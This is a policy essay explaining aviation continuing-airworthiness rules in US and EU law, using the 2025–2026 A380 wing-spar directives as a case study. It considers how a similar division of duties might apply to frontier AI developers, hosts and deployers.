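# Type certificate holders, operators and continuing airworthiness: a model for dividing duties over frontier AI

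## Who answers for an aircraft after it is sold

Continuing airworthiness is the aviation regulators' term for the processes that keep an aircraft safe to fly and consistent with its approved design throughout its life. The company that designed the aircraft remains responsible for the design long after delivery, the airline is responsible for the condition of each aircraft it flies, and public authorities oversee both and can order them to act. In the United States, this arrangement has developed since the Air Commerce Act of 1926, and the government certified its first civil aircraft, the Buhl-Verville Airster biplane, in March 1927, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998), a study of the American regulator's certification work.

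Companies that build the most capable AI models are now in a position somewhat like an aircraft manufacturer's. They design a product that many other people then run, often in settings the designers never see. To judge whether aviation's division of duties would suit these companies, it helps to see how it works in practice. An order that European regulators issued in June 2026 about cracks in the wings of the Airbus A380 involved nearly every party that holds one of those duties.

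### The A380 wing-spar orders

On 22 June 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which oversees the design of the A380, the world's largest passenger jet, ordered urgent inspections of sixteen of the aircraft. The problem was in the mid-spars, the middle ones of the long beams that run inside each wing and carry much of the load in flight. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2026-0119-E* (2026) required airlines to inspect five of the aircraft before their next flight and the other eleven within 25 flight cycles, each cycle being one take-off, flight and landing. Emirates flew fifteen of the sixteen and Qantas the other, Euronews (2026) reported, and EASA did not ground the rest of the fleet.

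EASA left it to Airbus to say how to inspect a mid-spar, and told the airlines to contact Airbus and follow its instructions. An airline that found something wrong had to get repair instructions from Airbus before the aircraft flew again. Airlines also had to send Airbus the result of each inspection within seven days, even if they found nothing, because working out how far a problem extends requires information on sound wings as well as cracked ones. The only exception for the five most urgent cases was that the aircraft could make up to three flights, without passengers, to reach a place equipped for the inspection.

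The June order followed a less urgent one. After reports of cracks in the mid-spars of several A380s, Airbus sent airlines an alert on 4 November 2025 with instructions for finding them. The next day, EASA published a proposal to make mid-spar inspections compulsory. It received no comments in the four weeks it allowed, and issued *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0280* (2025) on 11 December. The directive covered every A380 ever built and required a first inspection within 39 months, or sooner for an aircraft coming out of more than a year's storage, with repeats at least every 36 months. Airlines had to report those results to Airbus too. A review of the results turned the routine programme into an emergency, because the cracks on certain aircraft looked serious enough to weaken the wing.

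Airbus said the sixteen were all the A380s "with the same production history", according to Gulf News' *Airbus to inspect 16 A380s after cracks found on plane wings*. Airbus could find that pattern because it held the production records and received every airline's inspection results. Qantas, with one affected aircraft, could hardly have found it by inspecting its own fleet.

EASA had described the June order as an interim measure, and in November it added eight more aircraft, with a deadline of 31 January 2027, according to TecStudio's *EASA inclui mais oito Airbus A380 em inspeções aceleradas nas asas* (2026). That brought the total to 24, the same figure given in *EASA expands A380 spar checks to 24 aircraft*, a brief from the aviation information service CAPA.

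Earlier orders on A380 spars had widened similarly. When cracks appeared in a different beam, the outer rear spar, EASA first proposed checking only the 25 oldest sets of wings but warned that it might include more, FlightGlobal reported. Broderick and Flottau report in *Storage May Exacerbate Airbus A380 Wing-Spar Crack Issue* that EASA later adopted broader criteria on Airbus's recommendation, because aircraft left idle in severe conditions, as well as old ones, seemed susceptible. Although these orders do not all concern the same spar, they show the regulator and the manufacturer revising their view of which aircraft are at risk, years after they had approved and sold the design.

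### The design and the individual aircraft

Two approvals stand behind each of these A380s, and much of the division of duties follows from the difference between them.

One approval covers the type design, the approved drawings, specifications and limits that define an aircraft model. A regulator examines the design against its safety standards and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate. Airbus holds the certificate for the A380, which makes it that model's type certificate holder. Later changes to the design need their own approval, but the regulator does not repeat the whole examination for each aircraft built.

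The other approval, the certificate of airworthiness (in American usage, an airworthiness certificate), covers an individual aircraft. It certifies that the aircraft conforms to its type design and is in condition for safe operation. No one may lawfully operate a civil aircraft in the United States without one. American law adds a production certificate between these two approvals, by which the regulator accepts that a manufacturer can build aircraft that match the approved design.

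An aircraft can therefore be unsafe in two ways. It may have departed from a good design because a mechanic fitted the wrong bolt or an airline skipped an inspection, in which case the fault is confined to that aircraft and can be fixed there. Or it may match its approved design in every detail and still be dangerous because the designers misjudged how the metal would age, and then repairing one aircraft does nothing for the others. A flaw in how the factory built a batch falls between the two, and the A380 cracks would be of this kind if production history turns out to explain them. EASA's December 2025 requirement fits a problem that extends beyond one wing, because an airline that had repaired a cracked spar still had to keep inspecting it unless Airbus's repair instructions specified otherwise.

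A regulator has to approve a design without being certain that it is free of such flaws, because the safety standard is too strict to confirm through test flights alone. The National Research Council gives the goal for a safety-critical system as a chance of failure no greater than one in a billion for each hour of flight. A hundred test aircraft flying ten hours a day would need more than 2,700 years to accumulate a billion hours. Designers therefore have to rely on analysis, tests of parts, and assumptions about how airlines will fly and maintain the aircraft. Those assumptions can be checked against a large number of real flights only after the aircraft enters service.

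### The companies and the authorities

The *type certificate holder* has duties towards the design for as long as it holds the certificate. In the United States, it must notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) of failures, malfunctions and defects it learns of, develop design changes to correct an unsafe condition, and build the correction into new aircraft, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The regulator finds an unsafe condition when it determines that a defect in a type requires mandatory correction. The holder's duties continue after the model is no longer for sale. Airbus stopped making the A380 in 2021 because it lacked orders, but some of Emirates' A380s may fly until 2041, the news agency dpa (2026) noted in its account of the June directive.

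The *operator* is the airline or other person that flies the aircraft and is responsible for its condition. It must make sure the aircraft gets the maintenance it needs and complies with every applicable mandatory order. Under American rules, as the National Research Council describes them, the operator keeps full responsibility even when it leases the aircraft or pays someone else to maintain it.

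Ownership is therefore a poor guide to who must act. Emirates leased six of its A380s from an investment structure of Lesha Bank, a Qatari bank, and agreed in 2026 to buy them, according to Up in the Sky's *Emirates neemt opmerkelijk besluit over zes Airbus A380's* (2026). Emirates operates the aircraft both before and after the sale, so on the rule just described it would answer for their condition throughout.

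A *maintenance organisation* is an approved body that does maintenance and certifies that it has done the work properly. Some airlines have their own, and others hire one, sometimes on another continent. When the June order came out, the one Qantas aircraft on the list, VH-OQI, was already undergoing heavy maintenance in Dresden, according to IANS's *EU orders urgent checks on 16 Emirates, Qantas A380s aircraft over wing cracks* (2026).

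Governments have two roles. The *State of Design* is the country whose authority oversees the type design. That authority decides whether a defect is an unsafe condition and what operators must do about it. For Airbus aircraft, EASA does this on behalf of the European Union's member states. The *State of Registry* is the country where a particular aircraft is registered. Its authority issues the certificate of airworthiness and makes sure the aircraft complies with mandatory orders. It can also agree to exceptions, which EASA's June directive allowed for. European regulators were responsible for VH-OQI's design and Australian regulators for its registration, while the aircraft itself was in a hangar in Germany.

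A regulator does not guarantee the aircraft it oversees. In 1984 the United States Supreme Court ruled that federal law barred two claims that the FAA had been negligent, one over its approval of an aircraft design and the other over its approval of a modification to a small aircraft. The Court explained that the manufacturer and the operator had the duty to make an aircraft conform to the safety rules, while the FAA kept "the responsibility for policing compliance".

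The manufacturer still has a part in keeping an aircraft airworthy after delivery, as the A380 case shows. The airlines had to keep the wings sound, but they could not do so without Airbus, which wrote the inspection method and the repairs and was the only company to receive everyone's results. The National Research Council describes the manufacturer as responsible for an aircraft's original airworthiness and the operator as primarily responsible for maintaining it. This is a fair description of who has the aircraft at each stage, but taken literally, it would misleadingly suggest that the manufacturer's part ends at delivery.

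### Advice and orders

The parties deal with one another largely through documents, and the most important fact about each is whether an operator may lawfully ignore it.

*Instructions for continued airworthiness* are the maintenance information that the type certificate holder must supply to owners. They include ordinary maintenance procedures and some mandatory limits, such as the number of flights after which an operator must replace a part even if it appears sound.

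When the manufacturer learns something new, it writes to operators, usually in a *service bulletin* or a *service letter*, which is generally less formal. For the cracks in the outer rear spar, Airbus planned a bulletin with detailed instructions for ultrasonic testing. The alert it sent in November 2025 was a more urgent notice of the same general kind. All of these are advisory unless a regulator makes their content mandatory. Airbus included instructions for several spars in the 2025 alert, but EASA made only the mid-spar inspections compulsory.

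An *airworthiness directive* is a legally binding order to inspect, modify or limit every affected aircraft. It specifies the aircraft, the action and the time allowed, and nobody may operate an aircraft in breach of it. The action can range from a flight manual amendment or software update to rebuilding part of the structure. Regulators normally consult before issuing a directive, but when the action cannot wait they skip the consultation and issue an emergency directive. EASA's *What are Airworthiness Directives?* gives thirty days as the usual dividing line. By that measure, the June order on the A380 was clearly an emergency and the December order clearly was not.

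### The same question about AI models

The corresponding vocabulary for AI is younger and people use it less consistently, so a few definitions are necessary.

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and do many other tasks. Training produces the *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it, most commonly by *fine-tuning*, which means training it on additional examples to change its weights and behaviour.

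A *scaffold* is the software, tools and permissions that someone places around a model. It changes what the model can do without changing the model's weights. In a plain chat window, a model can only produce text for a person to read, but the same model with a different scaffold can run programs, search a company's files or make payments.

The company that runs the model on its computers is the *host*, and the company that uses it in a product or for a task is the *deployer*. One company may be both, and a developer may host and deploy its own models.

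Suppose a bank builds an assistant to handle customers' queries. It takes a model from a frontier developer, fine-tunes it on old correspondence, gives it access to account records and runs it on a cloud company's machines. The bank is the deployer and the cloud company is the host. Some months later, the assistant begins to reveal one customer's details to another. If the cause lies in the developer's original weights, other companies' products may well have the same weakness. If it lies in the bank's fine-tuning or the permissions it granted, the problem could be the bank's alone. The bank sees only its own assistant, while the developer may be able to compare many uses of the model or may not know that this one exists.

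An AI developer might owe continuing duties over a model that others run, as Airbus does over an aircraft that Emirates flies. In June 2026 EASA was able to list the suspect A380s by serial number, and their operators knew whom to ask for instructions and where to send the results. Airbus knew enough about the wing to devise an inspection, and an aircraft could not legally fly if its operator missed the inspection deadline. A duty on AI developers would need a counterpart to each of these conditions, or a good reason for doing without it.

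## What the type certificate holder must keep doing

The law required Airbus to work out how to inspect and repair the A380's wings. In both the United States and the European Union, most of a type certificate holder's duties are in a set of rules called Part 21. The American text is *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. EASA publishes the European text with guidance on how to comply.

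Neither text sets an end date for the duties. An American type certificate lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or otherwise terminates it. A European one lasts indefinitely, as long as the holder keeps complying with Part 21.

### Collecting and reporting failures

European law requires a type certificate holder to run a system for collecting, investigating and analysing reports from service, so that it learns of defects it needs to correct. These include reports of near misses and of hazards that have not yet caused a failure. The holder must also tell known operators how to submit reports. EASA recommends in its guidance that holders examine failure rates and parts that airlines reject early, and compare what happens in service with what the designers assumed when they sought approval. It also advises holders to keep every safety report, because a report's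 importance may become obvious only later.

Some of the information comes from factories. If a European manufacturer discovers that it has released parts that may not match the design, it must tell the design's holder, and the two must investigate whether the difference could be dangerous. This cooperation matters most in cases like the A380's, where the suspect aircraft shared a production history.

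The main American reporting rule, section 21.3, does not spell out a collection system of this kind, although the FAA's *Design Approval Holder Reporting Requirements* includes collecting, monitoring and investigating safety events among the steps a company should take. Section 21.3 lists thirteen kinds of event, including a fire that starts from an equipment failure, an engine failure, a significant fatigue crack in the main structure, and the complete loss of more than one hydraulic or electrical power system. Once the holder determines that a failure or defect in something it made has led to one of these events, it has 24 hours to tell the FAA, or until Monday if the deadline falls on a weekend. It must also report a defect that could lead to one of these events, if the product has already left its quality system.

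The European time limit for reporting, in point 21.A.3A, is 72 hours. Britain kept the same limit after leaving the EU, in its own version of *Commission Regulation (EU) No 748/2012* (2012). The holder must report any failure, malfunction, defect or other occurrence it is aware of that has resulted in an unsafe condition or may do so, not just events on a fixed list. When the danger is immediate and particularly serious, EASA expects the holder to report at once, by the fastest means and with whatever details it has, and to send the full written report within the 72 hours. EASA's example is an engine that bursts and damages the aircraft's main structure.

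The American limit is a third as long as the European one, but it is not necessarily three times as strict, because both clocks start when the holder reaches a conclusion, which may be long after the event. In the United States the holder must have determined that a reportable failure has occurred, and in Europe it must have identified a possible unsafe condition. A company that takes months to decide that a run of odd failures is a safety problem may therefore not have missed a deadline. This makes the European duty to analyse incoming reports more important than the number of hours, since it gives a regulator grounds to ask why the company did not reach its conclusion sooner.

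The first report also starts an investigation. EASA expects the holder to give, within 30 days, its latest view on whether the condition is unsafe, the cause if known, and the measures it has taken or proposes. If the aircraft are to keep flying in the meantime, the holder should supply a risk assessment to support this. EASA encourages companies to finish the analysis within three months but accepts that some cases take longer, since a rushed investigation may miss the real cause. The American rule has a similar follow-up. If an accident investigation or a report from service shows that a defect in design data or manufacturing has made a product unsafe, the company approved to produce it must give the FAA its findings on request. It must also send the data the FAA needs to write a directive.

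Twin-engine airliners need special approval to fly routes on which they would be far from an airport if an engine stopped. For these approvals, the FAA requires more than reports of single failures. The holders of the type certificates for the aircraft and its engines must report, normally every month, on the reliability of the entire world fleet. They must also issue information to operators to keep the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns at or below a fixed limit. For aircraft approved to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, the limit is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over a rolling twelve months, or one per 50,000 hours. For most approvals beyond 180 minutes, it is half that. This duty is unusually demanding because the holders must keep the shutdown rate down on aircraft that other companies fly and maintain, mainly by advising those companies.

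### Designing the correction

Under point 21.A.3B of the European rules, if EASA decides to issue an airworthiness directive, the holder must propose the corrective action or inspection for operators to carry out and submit the details to EASA for approval. Once EASA approves, the holder must make the instructions available to all the owners or operators it knows of, and to anyone else who has to comply and asks for them.

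Section 21.99, in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, sets out the American duty. It applies when the FAA has issued a directive, finds that the design has to change, and asks the holder for a correction. The holder must then submit an appropriate design change and, after approval, give the descriptive data to all operators of the type. The FAA's short guide, *Design Approval Holders Obligations*, summarizes this as a duty to make the required design changes, but the regulation is narrower than that suggests. The holder has to produce the new design and the information needed to apply it, while the operator is responsible for the work on each existing aircraft.

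Section 21.99 also covers design changes that would make an aircraft safer when nothing about it is currently unsafe. The holder "may" submit such a change for approval but does not have to. If the FAA approves it, the manufacturer must tell all operators of the type about it.

### Instructions and records

Most of what an airline receives from the holder is unrelated to emergencies. If the application for a design's approval was made after 28 January 1981, section 21.50 requires the holder to give the aircraft's owner a complete set of instructions for continued airworthiness. The set is due when the aircraft is delivered or first receives its standard airworthiness certificate, whichever is later. The holder must then make the instructions, and any later changes, available to anyone the regulations require to follow them.

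The European rule, point 21.A.7, is similar. EASA explains in its guidance that the instructions should give the limits on the aircraft's use, how to tell when a part has deteriorated too far, and the minimum action needed to restore it. A holder may put a new model into service before finishing the instructions for some lengthy scheduled tasks, provided it supplies them before anyone needs them. Component makers often write part of the maintenance information. Where the aircraft's instructions depend on that information, the holder must either check it or satisfy itself that the makers' process for checking it is sound.

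Operators need the holder's engineers as well as its documents, because no manual can cover every case. After a hard landing, for example, the right inspection may depend on how heavily the aircraft touched down, and the holder may have to recalculate the loads from recorded flight data before it can tell mechanics what to look for.

The information is also commercially valuable, and a holder that maintains aircraft itself may not want to help rival workshops. In May 2024 Congress told the FAA to set up a committee on instructions for continued airworthiness. The law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates*, gives seats to members including type certificate holders, airlines, mechanics and independent repair stations. The committee had to consider both protecting manufacturers'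 intellectual property and making the instructions available to people doing maintenance. Congress evidently thought that a general duty to "make available" had left the matter unsettled.

A holder must also keep its own records, because it cannot redesign a part whose original calculations it has lost. European law requires it to maintain the design data that continuing airworthiness depends on. Under EASA's guidance, it should keep that data, and the evidence that the design met the safety standards, for as long as the product is in operation. If Emirates flies some of its A380s until 2041, Airbus must still be able to retrieve those records twenty years after it built the last A380.

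### The organisation behind the certificate

All these duties assume that the holder still employs people who understand the design. The European rules make this a condition of holding the certificate. With exceptions for some light aircraft, engines and propellers, a company that wants a type certificate must first show its capability by obtaining a *design organisation approval*, which EASA gives to the organisation rather than to a particular aircraft. Under point 21.A.44 of EASA's text, the holder must keep meeting that requirement after certification so that it can carry out its obligations. It may have another company do the work, but only under an agreement that ensures it is done properly.

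In the United States, by contrast, "any interested person may apply for a type certificate" (section 21.13). The applicant must still prove that the design meets the standards, which in practice takes considerable expertise, but Part 21 does not require applicants to have their design organisation separately approved first. The European approach seems better suited to duties that may last for decades. A successful certification shows that a company had competent engineers at the time, but it is little evidence that the company will still have them when a crack appears thirty years later.

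The United States has recently moved some way towards examining the organisation as well as the product. Under Part 5 of its aviation regulations, certain companies must run a *safety management system*, a formal process for finding hazards, assessing the risks and checking that the measures against them work. Syfert's *Requirements for production certificate holders* reproduces the rule for companies that, by 28 May 2024, both held a production certificate for a product and held or licensed its type certificate. They had to submit a plan for FAA approval by 28 November 2024 and must have the system working by 28 May 2027. They must maintain it while they have both roles, and show the FAA on request that they have it. A separate provision applies Part 5 to type certificate holders that license their certificates to another manufacturer. In Europe, the rules for approved design organisations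 include a corresponding requirement.

The two systems also differ when a certificate changes hands. In Europe, the holder may transfer it only to a company that is able to take on the obligations and has demonstrated its capability. The design records should go with it. In the United States, section 21.47 requires the seller to notify the FAA in writing before the transfer, giving the certificate number, the buyer's name and address, and the expected date, but it doesn't require the buyer to show competence. If the transfer would move the design from United States oversight to another country's, the two countries must also have an agreement on accepting the product.

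Both systems place most of the duties on "the holder", so whoever acquires the certificate acquires them too. The new holder becomes responsible for aircraft it may not have helped design, as Boeing did for the MD-11. The American reporting rule is a poor fit here because it covers products "manufactured by" the holder, and a buyer may have manufactured none of the aircraft in service. The European rule avoids this problem by covering any product to which the certificate applies. If nobody takes over a certificate, there may be no company left to carry out the duties.

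### Why the FAA began to bind designers directly

For a long time, the obvious way to make aircraft already in service safer was to order operators to act. This works well when operators have the necessary information or can easily buy it, but badly when the design must be re-examined, because an airline does not have the original analysis and cannot make the designer repeat it. A government would face the same problem if it ordered every company using an AI model to remove a flaw in the model's weights but required nothing of the developer.

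In 2001 the FAA put a duty of this kind on designers through Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 88 (SFAR 88), which concerned sources of ignition inside aircraft fuel tanks. It applied to holders of type certificates issued since the beginning of 1958 for turbine-powered transport aircraft that could carry at least 30 passengers or 7,500 pounds of payload. It also applied to holders of supplemental type certificates, which are approvals of major design changes, if their modifications affected the fuel tank system.

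Each company had to review the fuel tank system against specified safety requirements. If the design fell short, the company had to develop all the changes needed to meet them, and the maintenance and inspection instructions needed to keep ignition sources from developing later. It then had to submit a report to the FAA for approval. For existing designs, the deadline was 6 December 2002 for type certificate holders and 6 June 2003 for holders of supplemental certificates. The FAA could allow more time to develop the changes, but only if the company had finished its review and identified the changes on time. The FAA would consider, among other factors, the company's "demonstrated aggressiveness" in carrying out the review.

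Section 21.99 requires a certificate holder to correct a defect after the FAA has found something unsafe and issued a directive. SFAR 88 went further by requiring every holder in the class to look for problems, including holders whose aircraft had given no trouble. Some of the designs were more than forty years old.

The FAA made this approach general policy on 12 July 2005 in *Safety—A Shared Responsibility*. It announced a "new direction" for dealing with the airworthiness of transport aircraft but left the process for issuing airworthiness directives unchanged. According to a footnote, one question the agency meant to consider was whether some readily identifiable third party could develop the complex data and documents in time for operators to comply. This is a sensible test for deciding when to bind a designer. If several competent firms could supply the data, an order to the operators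 might be enough, but if only the designer can, the operators' compliance depends on a company the order does not bind.

In a companion notice, the FAA (2005) reported several lengthy comments on its proposed requirements for design approval holders, including some from Boeing, General Electric, airline associations and the French civil aviation authority. That autumn, the agency offered draft guidance for four planned initiatives. The FAA's *Proposed Advisory Circular 25-XX, Subpart I, Continued Airworthiness and Safety Improvements* (2005) lists the four, which dealt with aircraft systems, fuel tank flammability, ageing aircraft, and widespread fatigue damage, in which cracks develop at many points in a structure.

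As a result, companies that hold or apply for design approvals have had to comply since 10 December 2007 with the applicable requirements of Part 26, which covers continued airworthiness and safety improvements for transport aircraft. The FAA's guidance in *AC 26 1* treats the duties of designers and operators as two parts of the same programme, and traces that programme to the 2005 policy and a 2004 plan for fuel tanks and ageing aircraft.

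European law treats ageing similarly. The holder of a type certificate for a large aeroplane must ensure that its programme for preserving the structure remains valid throughout the aircraft's operational life, taking account of service experience and how operators currently use the aircraft. EASA expects the holder to have a plan for auditing the programme and its assumptions, and for reporting the result before the aircraft reaches any significant point in its life. The holder must therefore check periodically whether its original reasoning still holds, even if nothing has broken.

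### What the holder need not do, and who pays

The operator, not the holder, must inspect the aircraft the holder has sold and make sure that the airline follows the holder's instructions. The holder also does not have to keep every aircraft flyable, since EASA accepts that some are so deteriorated that the only reasonable course is to retire them. If an airline has added its own material to the maintenance information, the holder does not have to evaluate it again.

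American holders need not report a failure that has already happened if they determine that improper maintenance or use caused it. This keeps trivial cases away from the FAA, but it leaves the holder to judge whether the fault was its own or its customer's. EASA is more sceptical of that distinction. When a mechanic or pilot has made a mistake, its guidance on unsafe conditions recommends asking whether the design made the mistake easy, whether the manual was clear, and whether the same thing has happened before. If the answers point to the design or the procedures, the problem may affect every aircraft of the type.

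Part 21 assigns the work of a correction but not the cost. Neither section 21.99 nor point 21.A.3B requires the holder to pay for the parts, the mechanics' time, or the income an airline loses while the aircraft is grounded. Since the holder must do the engineering and the operator must have the work carried out, each presumably pays for its own share unless a warranty, contract or court ruling provides otherwise. The operator's share may be much larger, especially when a small design change means taking apart many aircraft, so an order can cost the company responsible for a flaw less than it costs the companies that bought the product.

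The risk of being sued also gives the holder a reason to take care, but the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 weakens that reason for old light aircraft in the United States by limiting manufacturers' liability. The Act may also make a company more willing to keep the certificate for an old design, since doing so exposes it to less liability. The duties to report failures and design corrections have no comparable age limit, so the regulator's role matters more for these aircraft.

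### The duties in US and EU law

1. **Collect and analyse reports of failures in service.** This is an explicit general duty in the EU (21.A.3A). The US has a specific rule on monitoring aircraft approved for long diversions (21.4).
2. **Report dangerous failures to the authority.** The limit is 24 hours after the holder determines that a reportable failure has occurred in the US (21.3), and 72 hours after it identifies a possible unsafe condition in the EU (21.A.3A).
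3. **Investigate the cause and tell the authority what should be done.** The FAA must request this from the production approval holder (21.3), while in the EU it follows from the report (21.A.3A).
4. **Design the correction and give operators the data to carry it out** (US 21.99; EU 21.A.3B).
5. **Provide instructions for continued airworthiness and keep them up to date** (US 21.50; EU 21.A.7).
6. **Re-examine designs already in service when the rules require it**, even without a known defect (US SFAR 88, 21.7 and Part 26; EU 21.A.65 for the structure of large aeroplanes).
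7. **Keep the design records** for as long as the type remains in operation (EU 21.A.5 and its guidance).
8. **Run a safety management system** (US 14 CFR Part 5, for the companies it covers; in the EU, as part of the rules for design organisations).
9. **Remain capable of doing all this, and transfer the certificate only to a company that is also capable** (EU 21.A.44 and 21.A.47). The US rule on transfers requires notice to the FAA (21.47).

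## What operators and maintenance organisations must do

Airbus can design a repair for a cracked wing spar, but in the United States the airline is responsible for getting the work done. Section 121.363, in the eCFR's *Subpart L—Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*, makes each airline "primarily responsible" for the airworthiness of its aircraft, including the engines and parts, and for maintaining them as its own manual and the FAA's regulations require. An airline may hire another company to do the work, but it remains responsible.

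European law produces nearly the same result but starts with the owner. Under EASA's *Annex I (Part-M)*, the rules on keeping individual aircraft airworthy, the owner must make sure that no flight takes place unless the aircraft is airworthy, has a valid certificate and has had the maintenance in its approved programme. When an airline licensed in the EU uses the aircraft, that airline has the duty as the operator, even if a bank owns the aircraft.

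### Contracting out the work

An airline is responsible in name only if it sends aircraft away for heavy maintenance without knowing what the contractor is doing. Following an Act of Congress, the FAA (2015) required contractors to work under the airline's supervision and control. The Act covered only airlines that operate under Part 121, the main American rules for airlines, but the FAA extended the requirement to some operators under Part 135, which covers charter and commuter flying.

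The airline must now be "directly in charge" of any contracted work that could endanger the aircraft if a mechanic did it badly, and of all regularly scheduled maintenance. Its representative must be available when the mechanics need an instruction or a decision, but does not have to stand beside them. The contractor must follow the airline's maintenance manual. The airline also gives the FAA a list of its contractors, with the street address of each place they work and the kind of work they do there, and updates it every month.

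The manual must identify the tasks that could make an aircraft unsafe if done wrongly, and a qualified inspector who did not do the work must check each one. Only a supervisor in the inspection unit, or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule the inspector. The manual must also have a procedure for work left unfinished at the end of a shift, when one mechanic may assume that another has tightened the last bolts.

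A mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft can cause both to fail. For twin-engine aircraft that fly routes far from an airport, airlines therefore normally may not maintain the same critical system on both engines during one visit. If they cannot avoid it, they must use a different technician for each engine or have a second qualified person directly supervise the work, and then test the result.

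### The manager, the workshop and the signature

The EU divides the operator's side into two functions and requires an approval for each. A *continuing airworthiness management organisation*, or CAMO, works out what maintenance an aircraft needs and when, orders it, and keeps the records. A maintenance organisation approved under separate rules, Part-145, carries out the maintenance. An airline may hold both approvals.

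An airline may contract maintenance to any suitably approved organisation, but it must normally be its own CAMO. A 2022 amendment allows airlines in the same corporate group to share one. The shared CAMO takes over the management tasks, but each airline remains ultimately responsible for its aircraft and must assess whether the CAMO is capable of the job. The stricter rule for management seems sensible, because an airline can operate without its own mechanics but can hardly decide whether its aircraft should fly if it doesn't know their condition. The rules are looser for private owners of small aircraft, who may do the management themselves.

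After maintenance, the aircraft may not fly until someone has signed a *certificate of release to service*. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, Britain's version of the European rule, requires authorised certifying staff to sign it on behalf of the maintenance organisation. They must first verify that the organisation has properly carried out all the work ordered, and there must be no known breach of the rules that would endanger the flight.

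The person who signs for work on a complete aircraft must hold a personal licence, according to EASA's *Part-145*, a set of answers to questions about the rules. If a specialist tests the structure for hidden damage, the specialist signs for that test, but licensed staff release the aircraft. A subcontractor's employee may sign, but only after the maintenance organisation has assessed and authorised that person. The certificate still carries the approved organisation's reference, so that organisation remains responsible for the work.

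The UK CAA's *GM1 145.A.50(a) Certification of maintenance* explains that a signed release certifies the work in the order or contract and does not necessarily mean that the aircraft is airworthy. A workshop may change a wheel correctly without knowing that the airline has forgotten to order another task. However, the workshop cannot ignore everything outside its order. British guidance treats an overdue airworthiness directive as a hazard to flight safety, so certifying staff who know of one have a reason to withhold the release.

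EASA proposed similar guidance for Part-M in its *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (B)* (2025). Under this guidance, the operator or its CAMO should check that the workshop has released or properly deferred every task ordered, but need not audit how the workshop meets the conditions of its approval. An operator in Europe can therefore rely considerably on the authority's approval of the workshop. The American rule is stricter for the airline, which must itself be in charge of the work. The difference is one of degree, since a CAMO must also supervise maintenance, at least under the UK CAA's *CAMO.A.315 Continuing airworthiness management*.

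Mechanics often find defects that nobody asked them to look for. They must report these to whoever manages the aircraft's airworthiness and get agreement to fix them. If the manager refuses, the airline can postpone the repair, but the workshop may release the aircraft only within its approved limitations and must record on the release certificate that the work is incomplete.

Airlines and workshops may not invent their own repairs. Under Part-M, repairs and modifications must follow data from EASA, an approved design organisation or another source that the rules recognise. When damage goes beyond what the published repairs cover, mechanics can replace the part or ask the type certificate holder for help. It makes sense to be strict about both repairs and shortcuts in ordinary maintenance, because mechanics usually have no means of calculating the resulting loads. A faster way to remove a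 heavy component, for example, may look harmless but put a load on its mountings that the designers never considered.

### Making and changing the maintenance programme

An airline can start its maintenance programme for a new model from a minimum set of scheduled tasks and intervals, which the manufacturer, the airlines and the regulators agree on first. An industry steering committee divides the aircraft among working groups, usually one for each system, such as the hydraulics or the flight controls. AviationPros' *Scheduled Maintenance Tasks* describes a large role for the manufacturer's staff, who advise the groups on design details. FAA observers usually take part as well, partly to raise regulatory objections before the groups finish.

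The groups use a method called MSG-3, which starts from the consequences of a failure. If a part can fail without danger and at little cost, it may need no scheduled work. If its failure would be dangerous, the group looks for a task that will prevent the failure or catch it in time. According to *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)*, the steering committee submits the complete schedule to a Maintenance Review Board of regulators, which approves the initial programme. In a draft of the FAA's *AC 121-22D*, the approved requirements become a basis for each operator's programme, and the industry revises them, with FAA approval, as new analysis comes in.

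An operator's maintenance programme has to fit how it uses the aircraft. Two airlines may fly the same model, one on long routes between dry inland cities and the other on short routes along a humid coast. The second airline's aircraft are likely to corrode more and use their landing gear more often. In Europe, the programme must normally comply with the type certificate holder's instructions for continued airworthiness, and the authority where the aircraft is registered normally approves it. The operator can add tasks or do existing ones more often.

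The operator can also ask to do tasks less often, which the industry calls *escalating* an interval, but it needs data from its own reviews to support the request. Some CAMOs have a pre-approved procedure for accepting changes to a programme themselves, but only the authority can approve a longer interval for a safety-related task.

*Airworthiness limitations* are the mandatory limits in the holder's instructions. Only EASA can agree to a longer interval for these, even where another authority approves the rest of the programme. This makes sense because such a limit usually depends on fatigue tests and calculations for the whole type, which one airline's experience can do little to confirm or refute.

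Evidence for a longer maintenance interval can mislead even when an airline has collected it honestly. If mechanics grease a mechanism every 500 hours and find little wear, they have good evidence that this interval is short enough, but they know much less about what would happen at 1,500 hours. If the airline also measures the wear less often, the part may deteriorate faster and go unchecked for longer. An official who considers each change separately might find both reasonable.

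Operators therefore have to keep checking whether the programme works. EASA expects them to review its details at least once a year. For large or complex aircraft whose programme is based on the steering-group method, they must also run a *reliability programme*, which uses experience in service to judge whether the tasks are effective and the intervals are right. This may lead them to add or drop tasks, or to shorten or lengthen intervals. US airlines must have a system of "continuing analysis and surveillance" that covers contractors' work as well as their own. If the FAA finds a programme inadequate, it can order changes. The airline has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and the order is on hold in the meantime except in an emergency.

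Much of this checking concerns small defects. An airline may fly with certain equipment out of order, within the limits of an approved *minimum equipment list*, and repair it later. EASA recommends considering the combined effect of all the repairs postponed on one aircraft, and watching for defects that keep coming back. If mechanics have fixed the same fault five times in a month, they may not have found the cause.

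### Answering a bulletin

An operator may lawfully decline to follow a service bulletin, but an airline in Europe must assess it first. Its continuing airworthiness management organisation (CAMO) must have a procedure for assessing non-mandatory modifications and inspections and deciding whether to adopt them. An EU airline with A380s would therefore have had to assess Airbus's alert of November 2025 even if EASA had never issued a directive. The UK CAA's guidance, *AMC1 CAMO.A.315(b)(4) Continuing airworthiness management*, applies the same policy to service letters.

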